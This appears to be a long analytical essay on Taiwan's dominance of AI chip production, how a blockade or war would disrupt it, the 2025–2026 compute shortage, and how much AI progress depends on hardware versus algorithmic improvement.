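Taiwan probably makes around nine tenths of the world's AI processors, allowing for TSMC's production in Arizona and Huawei's Chinese-made chips. This is an estimate, because TSMC doesn't publish how many AI processors each of its fabs makes. DW puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at over 90 percent, and Haver Analytics cites a November 2025 report that Nvidia buys all its top GPUs from TSMC. In 2026, TSMC's only fab outside Taiwan that can make such chips is its first one in Arizona, which has a 4 nm process. TSMC makes all its 3 nm and 2 nm chips in Taiwan.

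Taiwan's share of advanced packaging is probably about as high. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for a permit for a packaging plant in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan, and TVBS reports that the company plans to complete two there by 2028. SPIL, which handles some of the packaging that TSMC lacks the capacity to do, is also Taiwanese.

C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, told investors in July that a shortage of packaging was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's rival method. But in October he said he knew of no other company mass-producing packages as large as TSMC's, which are five times the area a lithography machine can expose at once (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). If production in Taiwan stopped, AI companies might therefore have processors from Arizona and memory from South Korea but few places to package them together.

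Samsung could keep making chips in South Korea. Zeng reports that Samsung's 2 nm yields are gradually improving and that the company is using the process to make a phone processor and cryptocurrency mining chips. These are much smaller than AI processors, so they are easier to make without defects. South Korean companies also make most of the world's HBM, but each stack sits on a base die that controls it. Samsung makes its own base dies, while SK hynix buys those for its newest HBM from TSMC. Intel has a 2 nm-class process and its own packaging, but little experience of making large chips for other companies. In Japan, TSMC makes only older kinds of chip, and it won't start 3 nm production there until 2028.

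Even if Samsung and Intel had room for Nvidia's orders, they couldn't make its chips from the existing designs. According to the industry blog SemiWiki, moving a design from TSMC's 5 nm process to its 3 nm process is much easier than moving it to one of Samsung's newest processes. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a chip designer needs about five years to learn a new process, test it and reach large volumes. Wei has an interest in making a switch sound hard, and designers could probably move faster in an emergency, but it would still take them years.

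### Blockade, invasion and destruction

How long the chip supply would take to recover depends on what the war did to the fabs and their staff. The recovery times below are rough estimates based on past accidents and on how long new fabs take to build.

| Event | Why production stops | What survives | Time until most output returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Fuel, chemicals and parts run out | Fabs and staff | The blockade plus several months |
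| Invasion, fabs intact | Staff leave and foreign suppliers withdraw | Buildings and perhaps working machines | Years, if ever |
| Destruction of the fabs | Buildings and machines are gone | Fabs abroad and some of the engineers | Perhaps five to ten years |

A blockade would affect the fabs mainly by reducing their power supply. Taiwan imports more than 95 percent of its energy and generates over 80 percent of its electricity from gas and coal. It closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. *Lights Out?* (2025), a report by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham on war games of a Chinese blockade, estimates that without imports Taiwan would run out of gas in about 10 days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks.

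TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so the government could in principle keep the fabs running for a while by cutting off other users. But hospitals, water pumps and the armed forces would need that power too. The fabs would also run short of chemicals, wafers and spare parts, most of which arrive by ship or plane. A partial blockade would do less damage. Finished chips are light enough to fly out, so companies could keep exporting their stocks if the airports stayed open.

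The war with Iran mildly tested Taiwan's gas supply in 2026. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off Qatar, which had supplied roughly a third of Taiwan's liquefied gas. In mid-April TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough gas through at least May and was looking for more. The company's revenue rose in both of the following quarters, so any power shortage can't have reduced its production much. As with helium, Taiwan could still buy gas from other suppliers, but a blockade would prevent that.

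In January, before that war, Wei already doubted whether there would be enough electricity for TSMC's expansion, according to the Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. The economics ministry replied that there was no need to worry.

After a blockade, Taiwan's fabs would recover more slowly than TSMC's did after the 2024 earthquake, which didn't cut off their power. Toshiba's flash memory fabs took six weeks to recover from a 13-minute power outage. Taiwan's fabs would also all have to restart at once, competing for the same service engineers and spare parts. A leading-edge wafer spends about three months in the fab, so the first new chips would come out at least a few months after the restart.

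An invasion would probably also interrupt fuel and shipping, and it could damage the fabs even if it failed. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), an earlier set of war games by the same three researchers, simulated an invasion in 2026. In most of the 24 games, China failed to conquer Taiwan, but both sides suffered heavy losses. These results suggest that TSMC could lose years of production without China gaining any chips, but they aren't a reliable estimate of China's chances, because war games depend on their designers' assumptions.

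### Why a captured fab might not run

China could capture every fab undamaged and still be unable to operate them. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would make the fabs inoperable because they depend on constant contact with companies in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and fault diagnosis. Later that year Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's intelligence chief, told legislators that blowing up the fabs was unnecessary for the same reason. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* quotes the remark that without key equipment such as ASML's machines, "there is no way TSMC can continue its production."

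The engineers might be even harder to replace than the parts. TSMC is still improving its newest processes, and many of the people who know how to raise yields live in Taiwan. TSMC starts each new node there so that production stays close to its research staff. Some engineers would flee an invasion, and others might refuse to work for the new owners. ASML keeps specialists near the fabs and would presumably withdraw them.

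ASML and TSMC may also be able to disable the EUV machines remotely if China invades. Bloomberg reported this in May 2024, citing unnamed people (South China Morning Post, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). US officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with both companies, according to insideHPC's *Report TSMC's ASML chip machines can be remotely shut down* (2024). ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines, and the Dutch had run simulations of an invasion. Both companies declined to comment.

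The Tom's Hardware headline calls this a "self-destruct," which goes further than the report. ASML reportedly said only that it could disable the machines, and nobody has said publicly whether this would be permanent. If it isn't, ASML could switch them back on after a failed invasion, and Taiwan would avoid waiting years for replacements.

A disabled machine could still be valuable to China. By late 2025, Chinese engineers had built an EUV prototype that produced light but had not made working chips. Dozens of complete machines would give them parts to copy, and they might be able to repair some of the machines. They have plenty of practice with foreign tools, since SMIC makes fairly advanced chips on older ASML machines. Liu and Chen were probably right that China couldn't get leading-edge chips from a captured fab in the first year or two, but their arguments are much weaker over ten years.

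### How long rebuilding would take

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the best evidence of how long a leading-edge fab takes to build outside Taiwan. TSMC announced it in 2020, started construction in 2021 and began commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024. That was about four and a half years after the announcement, even though TSMC already knew how to run the fab's 4 nm process. In July 2026 the fab was still increasing production but already contributing to profits, as Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

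TSMC has since become faster:

| Fab | Process | Progress and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, second | 3 nm | Building finished, machines going in from late 2026, volume production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third | 2 nm class | Machines to go in from September 2027, first contribution in 2028 at the earliest |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second | 3 nm | Volume production in 2028 |
| Tainan, Taiwan, additional fab | 3 nm | Announced October 2026, volume production in the first half of 2028 |

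The 2028 date for Arizona's third fab comes from *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026). *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (Hartware, 2026), which relies on a Taiwanese newspaper, says that the first Arizona fab took up to three years to build, but that TSMC now needs only four or five quarters for construction abroad. It attributes the improvement to experience with local suppliers and regulations.

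Replacing Taiwan's fabs would probably take more than two or three years, even with heavy spending. The additional fab in Tainan should reach volume production less than two years after its announcement, but TSMC can build that quickly there because its engineers, suppliers and other fabs are already nearby, and a war could remove all of these. TSMC's early years in Arizona are a better guide, though even they may give too optimistic an estimate, because TSMC was able to send experienced staff from Taiwan.

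A 2 nm fab costs $25 to $35 billion to build and equip, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). Twenty of them would cost $500 to $700 billion, about eight to twelve times TSMC's record investment budget for 2026. Governments and AI companies could probably raise that much in an emergency, but they couldn't buy the chipmaking machines right away.

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025. TSMC doesn't publish how many it owns, but if a war destroyed 150 of them, ASML would need about three years at that rate to replace them, even if Samsung, Intel and the memory makers bought none. ASML is expanding its EUV capacity for 2028, as an analyst mentioned on TSMC's July call, and that would shorten the wait. But TSMC was already describing the supply of chipmaking tools as tight in October 2026.

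The development of new processes would probably take the longest to recover. Wei says TSMC now needs five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity for it and reach high volumes. If the company lost its research staff, a replacement fab could at best make the chips TSMC was making when the war began.

The damage also depends on when a war starts. Hartware reports that fabs outside Taiwan could account for about 20 percent of TSMC's total capacity by 2028, and that the United States could have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below by 2030. A war in 2030 would leave much more production intact than one in 2026. Haver Analytics argues that these fabs are extensions of TSMC's operations in Taiwan rather than substitutes, since research and trial production stay on the island. That seems right for new processes, but a fab that already has its machines, trained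 staff and a stable process could probably keep running for years if it got supplies from outside Taiwan.

### Estimates of the damage

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of the world's yearly output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. The estimate for a war includes lost trade, sanctions and financial panic as well as the loss of chips.

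TSMC's results and forecasts imply revenue of about $176 billion for 2026, less than 0.2 percent of world output. The estimated losses are much larger because other companies can't finish a car or a phone if one of its chips is missing. Goldman Sachs estimated that a 20 percent shortage of chips in 2021 reduced economic growth by 0.5 to 1 percent. Multiplying this by five gives a loss of 2.5 to 5 percent if all chips disappeared. The real loss would probably be larger, because manufacturers can ration chips during a small shortage but must close when they have none.

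More of the damage would fall on AI now than when Bloomberg made its estimate. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in less than half of TSMC's revenue then. By the third quarter of 2026 its share was 68 percent, compared with 21 percent for smartphones, according to 张. Data centers can keep running without new chips, but a phone factory can't, so more of the loss would now be missed growth.

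Losing Taiwan would cut the output of AI processors almost as much as the gloomiest forecasts suggest, but an equally large fall in total chip production is implausible. In 2022, the forecasters predicted that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years and that replacing Taiwan's industry would cost trillions of dollars. They assumed that TSMC made over half of the world's semiconductors. TSMC does most of the world's contract chip manufacturing, but companies such as Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Intel make huge numbers of their own chips in other countries.

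Fifteen years also looks too long for fabs. By 2026 Samsung and Intel had 2 nm-class chips on sale, and TSMC had shown it could run a 4 nm fab in the United States. The figure of trillions may be fair for the whole Taiwanese industry, including its packaging plants, older fabs and hundreds of suppliers, but is probably too high for the leading-edge fabs alone. If many of Taiwan's engineers were killed or trapped, though, a ten-year delay would be plausible.

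The discussion in 2022 was too optimistic in another respect. Some people doubted that closing fabs would make much difference, because they doubted that chipmakers were doubling the world's stock of computing power every 18 months. If the stock of AI chips grows as fast as their sales, it now doubles about every nine months. At that rate, even if a tenth of new supply survived the war, the world would lose about 35 percent of the AI computing expected in the first year and 68 percent in the second.

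If the supply of new AI chips stopped completely for four years and then grew at its old rate from where it had left off, the world would reach every later level of AI compute about four years late. AI progress would probably be delayed by less, because researchers would keep improving their methods and could use existing chips for longer.

### Would a threat to destroy the fabs prevent a war?

In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. Chinese industry depended heavily on those chips, so losing the fabs would badly damage China's economy even if the conquest succeeded. To make the threat believable, they suggested a mechanism that would destroy the fabs automatically once an invasion was confirmed.

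The proposal assumes that the fabs matter a great deal to China's decision. But the Chinese government has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and TSMC was founded only in 1987. A government willing to accept a major war and sanctions to get the island might also accept losing the fabs.

Export controls have also weakened the threat since 2021, because Chinese companies can no longer order their best AI chips from TSMC. If a war left Nvidia with 5 percent of its expected output for 2026, Nvidia would have the equivalent of 1.15 million H100s, not much more than Huawei's 880,000. Huawei would also have problems, since about a third of its chips use foreign memory. But China would lose far fewer AI chips than the United States, and Tom's Hardware suggests that China could even attack in order to deprive the United States of them.

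The threat is also hard to believe, because semiconductors make up around a fifth of Taiwan's economy, according to DW, and its people would still need an income after a war, whoever won. An automatic mechanism would prevent Taiwan from backing down, but a false alarm could then destroy the fabs in peacetime.

The United States could make the threat instead, but this would put it in conflict with Taiwan, the country it was trying to protect. In 2023, US congressman Seth Moulton said one idea under discussion was to tell China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. He added that the Taiwanese disliked the idea. Taiwan's then defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that his forces would not tolerate such an attack.

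Many people in Taiwan hope that the fabs act as a "silicon shield," meaning that other countries will defend the island because they need its chips. The United States would have less reason to fight for Taiwan if it planned to destroy the fabs or could get enough chips from Arizona.

A threat to disable the machines remotely is more credible, because doing so would kill nobody and might be reversible. It would stop China from using the fabs right after an invasion. But China has managed without TSMC's best chips for years, so the prospect of not getting them is unlikely to deter an invasion by itself.

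## The chip shortage of 2025 and 2026

In most of the cases so far, an accident, a war or a government took away part of the chip supply. In the current shortage, chip production kept growing quickly, but demand grew even faster. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly for AI, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. AI companies still couldn't get as many chips as they wanted. If hardware limits AI, some of the effects should be visible by now.

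### How to recognize a binding limit

An input limits production if having a little more of it would raise output. Suppose a company has enough processors for 100 AI chips, enough packaging for 90 and enough memory for 80. It can finish only 80 chips, and it could finish ten more if it had the memory for them. Extra processors or packaging alone would not raise output. Economists would call memory the binding constraint and say that processors and packaging are slack.

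Rising prices, long queues and a lack of idle stock are the usual outward signs of a binding constraint, but any of them can mislead. The price of memory roughly doubled after the 1993 resin explosion, although chipmakers had months of resin in stock. Queues can grow because customers who fear a shortage order more than they need. According to CNAS, customers did this after the pandemic and left chipmakers with too much capacity.

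Rising rental prices are good evidence that compute as a whole is scarce. CNAS found that Nvidia's H100 cost more to rent in the spring of 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though the arrival of better chips should have made it cheaper. Customers would be unlikely to pay more for old chips if they could easily get new ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

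Many AI chips seem to be sitting idle. By the end of 2025 companies had bought chips equal to about 20 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Sales are growing so fast that even a three-month installation time leaves a fifth of all chips uninstalled, so the gap doesn't show that the owners lacked electricity or buildings.

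### Which part of the supply chain is tightest?

| Input | Signs that it limits production | Signs of slack |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC's 3 nm lines at or above planned capacity since late 2025 | AI chips took only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025 |
| Packaging | Demand for CoWoS still above supply in October 2026 | Capacity grew almost fivefold in two years |
| Memory | Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025 | Little, though makers can move capacity between products |
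| Lithography tools | TSMC calls the supply of chipmaking tools tight | TSMC can convert some older lines |
| Electricity | Delays in building and connecting data centers | TSMC's own checks found cloud companies well prepared |

TSMC used about 70 percent of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025. According to CNAS, it was running those lines near or above their planned limit by the end of the year, partly by postponing maintenance. Customers booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028 and all the output of a fourth Arizona fab that TSMC hadn't started building. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom.

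TSMC's C.C. Wei said in June 2026 that demand exceeded what the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July he said the gap was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, 2026, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*).

According to Epoch AI, only about 12 percent of the advanced logic dies from TSMC's 3 to 5 nm lines went into AI chips between about September 2024 and August 2025, so AI companies could for a while get more capacity by outbidding phone makers. But AI designers have since been moving to 3 nm, which brings in only a third of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣*. Long contracts tie up much of that capacity, and TSMC reserves some for reliable customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. The 12 percent also leaves out the ordinary processors and network chips that AI data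 centers need from the same fabs.

Packaging was the main limit in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity then grew from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to around 70,000 at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which CNAS quotes, calls packaging "tight but easing." But a lack of CoWoS reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. Wei said in October that demand for CoWoS still exceeded supply, although TSMC adds a lot of capacity every year, according to 张.

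The clearest price evidence of the shortage is in memory. The price of some flash memory rose more than 300 percent in 2025, in addition to the jump in DRAM prices. CNAS explains that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so making more HBM leaves much less capacity for other memory. Each new generation of AI chip also carries more HBM. Analysts expected the shortage to shrink the global PC market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026. SK hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

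The evidence that lithography machines are the immediate limit is weaker. CNAS names clean rooms, which take years to build, as a main reason chipmakers can't respond quickly to demand. TSMC is also converting some of its 5 nm equipment to make more 3 nm chips without buying a complete new set of machines, according to 张. Machines may become a tighter limit as new buildings open. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants under way, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

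Electricity for data centers was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, but OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their problem had moved from power to chips. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the bottleneck "goes back and forth." TSMC sends its own teams to the United States to check whether cloud companies will have the buildings and power to use its chips. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* cites a June report that builders had started only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026. If that was accurate, chips could soon pile up in some places while other buyers go short.

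Suppliers tend to name their own product as the bottleneck. Wei says it is TSMC's wafers, not power, while SK hynix and Micron point to memory. They all benefit if customers believe supplies are short, so what buyers say and do is better evidence. Nvidia asked TSMC for more wafers. When Nvidia's H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, the company moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its newer Rubin chips, according to CNAS. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in October that she needed more advanced wafers and that memory was tight across the industry, according to *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp* (2026) in the investment newsletter Money Morning.

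Independent analysts mostly name memory and wafers as the main limits too. Epoch AI thinks HBM was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025, and CNAS lists logic wafers and memory as the joint top limits for 2026. Prices point more strongly to a memory shortage, but TSMC rations wafers partly by refusing orders, so a shortage of its wafers would show up less in prices. The evidence isn't good enough to rank the two.

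### Why the factories didn't keep up

TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had started the AI boom. They had reason to fear overbuilding. More than 20 significant companies made memory in the 1990s, and repeated gluts helped reduce them to three. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, because building too much would be a disaster for the company. Because fabs take years to build, decisions from 2023 still limit how many chips the industry can make in 2026.

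This caution had much the same effect that Branwen expected from regulating fabs. A handful of companies held back investment, and AI developers ended up with fewer chips than they would have bought. But the caution didn't last, because high profits gave the same companies a reason to build. In January, TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026, and by October it had raised that to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Elon Musk wants his proposed Terafab to start volume production in the second half of 2028, though he says the date is very uncertain. A government trying to restrict production would have to resist the same incentives for as long as its policy lasted.

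A shortage also gives more power to whoever allocates the chips. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that TSMC is using its bargaining power more and more openly. TSMC decides on commercial grounds, but when it refuses an order from Nvidia or Broadcom, it affects which AI projects get hardware. CNAS argues that scarcity also gives the US government more leverage, because each chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies. Nvidia's switch from the H200 to Rubin supports this, although the two chips use different TSMC processes, so canceling one H200 doesn't free up capacity for exactly one Rubin.

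### How fast the supply of compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates this figure to 8 January 2026. A later figure put the stock at 20 million at the end of 2025. The January total probably covered sales only up to about September, so the difference doesn't mean that the stock grew by a third in a few days. Both totals include chips that companies have received but not yet installed, and neither subtracts chips that owners have retired.

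Epoch AI also says that total capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch AI fitted this trend to the compute sold in each quarter rather than to the total stock. But if sales grow steadily for long enough, the stock ends up growing at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025.

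The October 2026 estimate of 2.5-fold yearly growth in sales (a doubling every nine months) is lower mainly because it starts in 2024 and so leaves out the 2023 boom, when sales grew roughly sixfold by Epoch AI's estimate. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had brought in no revenue by July 2026.

Better chips account for much of this growth. The largest cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and Epoch AI's *Venkat Somala* page reports that each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance every year. Together these give growth of about 2.5 times a year (1.7 × 1.49). Google's TPUs show the same pattern over a shorter period. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing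 power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

At these rates, the world's stock would reach roughly 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, companies bought about 13 million that year, and 2.5 times as many in 2026 would add about 33 million. The 33 million figure fits Epoch AI's separate estimate that Nvidia will make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, since Nvidia supplies about two thirds of the world's AI compute.

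Demand for AI computing seems to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the number of tokens (the pieces of text that AI models read and write) being processed was growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips could process was growing 3.4-fold. It estimated that Nvidia's newest chips alone could have produced all the tokens then in use if requests were short or medium-length, but long requests, such as those from AI agents working on large programs, need far more computing per token. At these growth rates, even a tenfold surplus of capacity would disappear in about two years. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are.

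### Taking a larger share of the chips

A leading developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's as long as the developer keeps taking a larger share. OpenAI has done this since 2023:

| End of year | Data center power | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.74 million |

OpenAI disclosed the power figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts them into chip counts by assuming that OpenAI added each type of Nvidia chip in proportion to Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave nearly the same result for 2025, 1.64 million. OpenAI's fleet therefore grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, while the world's stock tripled.

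It had room to grow, because at the end of 2025 it was using only about 11 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together the five used about 38 percent of the total. Some of these estimates are very rough, and DeepMind's ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The rest of the world's chips served smaller developers, cloud customers and systems that choose ads and posts for social networks.

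Developers can also take over chips that others already have. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI). The deal gave Anthropic additional compute equal to about a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025, without adding any chips to the world's supply.

The room for this kind of growth is limited. Epoch AI imagines two developers that together hold 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. The table extends this calculation to all five developers and to slower growth in the world's stock, with the developers' fleets still quadrupling every year.

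| Starting share | Years until 100%, if the stock triples yearly | Years until 100%, if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (two developers) | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 38% (five developers) | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The five developers would have to slow down before then, since other users won't give up all their chips. That could happen before 2028 on the less favorable assumptions, or around 2029 on the others. For them to keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year. It already spends close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

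This room would also lessen the effect of a halt in production. If factories had stopped making AI chips when two developers held 20 percent, those two could in theory have kept quadrupling their compute each year for 14 more months by taking over everyone else's. In practice they would get only part of it, but a halt would probably affect smaller users before the leading developers.

### Why better models don't show that chips are unimportant

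The shortage has had no visible effect on how fast the best models improve. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is an increase of about 15 points a year, the same rate Epoch AI measured between April 2024 and the end of 2025.

The leading developers' compute kept growing during the shortage. OpenAI had more than four times as much at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. If each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points to the index, compute growing at a steady rate should produce a steady rise like this one, so the rise doesn't show that hardware is unimportant. The index might have risen faster with unlimited chips, but nobody can observe that.

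Developers can also protect research by limiting customers' use of their models. Anthropic restricted how much people could use Claude at busy times of day. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so it could in principle have moved some from users to research. Because developers need months to install chips and train a model, some effects of a 2026 shortage may not appear until 2027.

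The steady rise doesn't prove that hardware drives progress either, because research methods were improving at the same time. A better test would be a period in which the leading developers' compute grew much more slowly. That may happen without any government stopping a fab if these developers run out of chips to take from others around 2028.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2×10^29 operations would be feasible by the end of the decade. It considered limits on electricity, chip production, training data and the time data takes to move between chips, and found that electricity was the tightest, followed by chip production.

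The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5×10^26 operations. The forecast run is 400 times larger. Compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run would reach the forecast size in early 2029. If training runs grew only as fast as sales of new chips, 2.5-fold a year, they would reach it in about 2032. The forecast therefore holds only if developers keep taking a larger share of the world's chips or using more of their own chips for a single run.

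Epoch AI was right that electricity was the tighter limit in 2024 and 2025, but chips have been the tighter limit in 2026. This doesn't refute a forecast for 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts by then, about eight times the capacity of Amazon's data center for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Chipmakers are now building the fabs they held off building in 2023, so electricity could be the tightest limit again before 2030.

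## Measuring how much AI progress depends on hardware

AI developers have improved their methods while buying more chips, and researchers have used statistics and small experiments to try to separate the effects of each on AI progress. Their results help estimate how much a halt in chip production could slow progress, because developers would keep their existing chips and could go on improving their methods.

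### Splitting a gain between chips and methods

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute for this year's model as for last year's, and better methods have cut the compute needed for any given result to a third. Effective compute has then grown 12-fold (4 × 3).

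Because the two factors multiply, the simplest way to divide the gain between them is to count doublings. A 12-fold gain is about 3.6 doublings. The extra chips supplied two of them and the better methods about 1.6, so hardware accounts for 56 percent of the gain. Without the extra chips, the developer would still have the threefold gain from methods, provided that research went just as well. Most of the disagreement is about whether research would go as well without those chips.

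### How fast do methods improve?

Many later studies start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analyzed hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to the summary in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The total gain over the period was about 22,000-fold.

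*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses test results instead. The best models soon all score near the top of any one benchmark, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty on that scale equals the model's capability.

The next step was to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute. Within each family of Meta's Llama models, the models differ in size but share the same data and methods, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. On average, each doubling of compute raised capability by about 0.12 units. Among leading models, capability at a fixed level of compute rose by about 0.3 units a year, roughly the gain expected from two and a half doublings of compute. Each year's improvement in methods therefore raised capability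 about as much as a sixfold increase in compute would.

The total is plausible. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, which leaves 0.25 for compute after subtracting the 0.3 from methods. To supply that, compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to its actual growth. But the split between methods and compute is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' range for the improvement from methods runs from 1-fold (no improvement) to 50-fold. The estimates from the first two Llama families were 5-fold and 4-fold. The estimate from the third, Llama 3.1, was 20-fold, because extra compute seemed to help it less, leaving more of the overall improvement to be explained by better methods. The researchers were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The two estimates that agree suggest a figure not far above the older one.

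The highest figures are for what Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. He estimated in 2025 that this compute falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Barnett, also at MIRI, says published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3- to 60-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two more estimates, 3.5-fold and 10-fold, which cover the whole process of making a model.

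The last column of the table shows what each estimate would mean for hardware if training compute grew fourfold a year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain from methods | Share of progress due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 57% |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 53% |
| Leading models on benchmarks | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 44% |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 38% |
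| Catching up with an existing model | 16- to 60-fold | Not comparable |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, while benchmark scores also reflect later stages of training, including the training that teaches reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. But a reasoning model also uses more compute for every answer, so some of this "algorithmic" gain comes from using more hardware when the model answers.

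Catching up is also easier than leading because a latecomer can copy, as Chinese developers do with published research and distillation. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their estimate. The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating how long a lead in compute will last, but a poor guide to how fast the leader would advance without new chips, since the leader has nobody to copy. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's present model in about two years at a threefold annual rate, but in less than seven months at a 60-fold rate.

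The effects of compute and methods are also hard to separate in the historical data, because the models with the newest methods have usually had the most compute too. A statistical fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could reduce the 2024 study's 22,000-fold total by about a factor of ten.

### Do better methods need bigger training runs?

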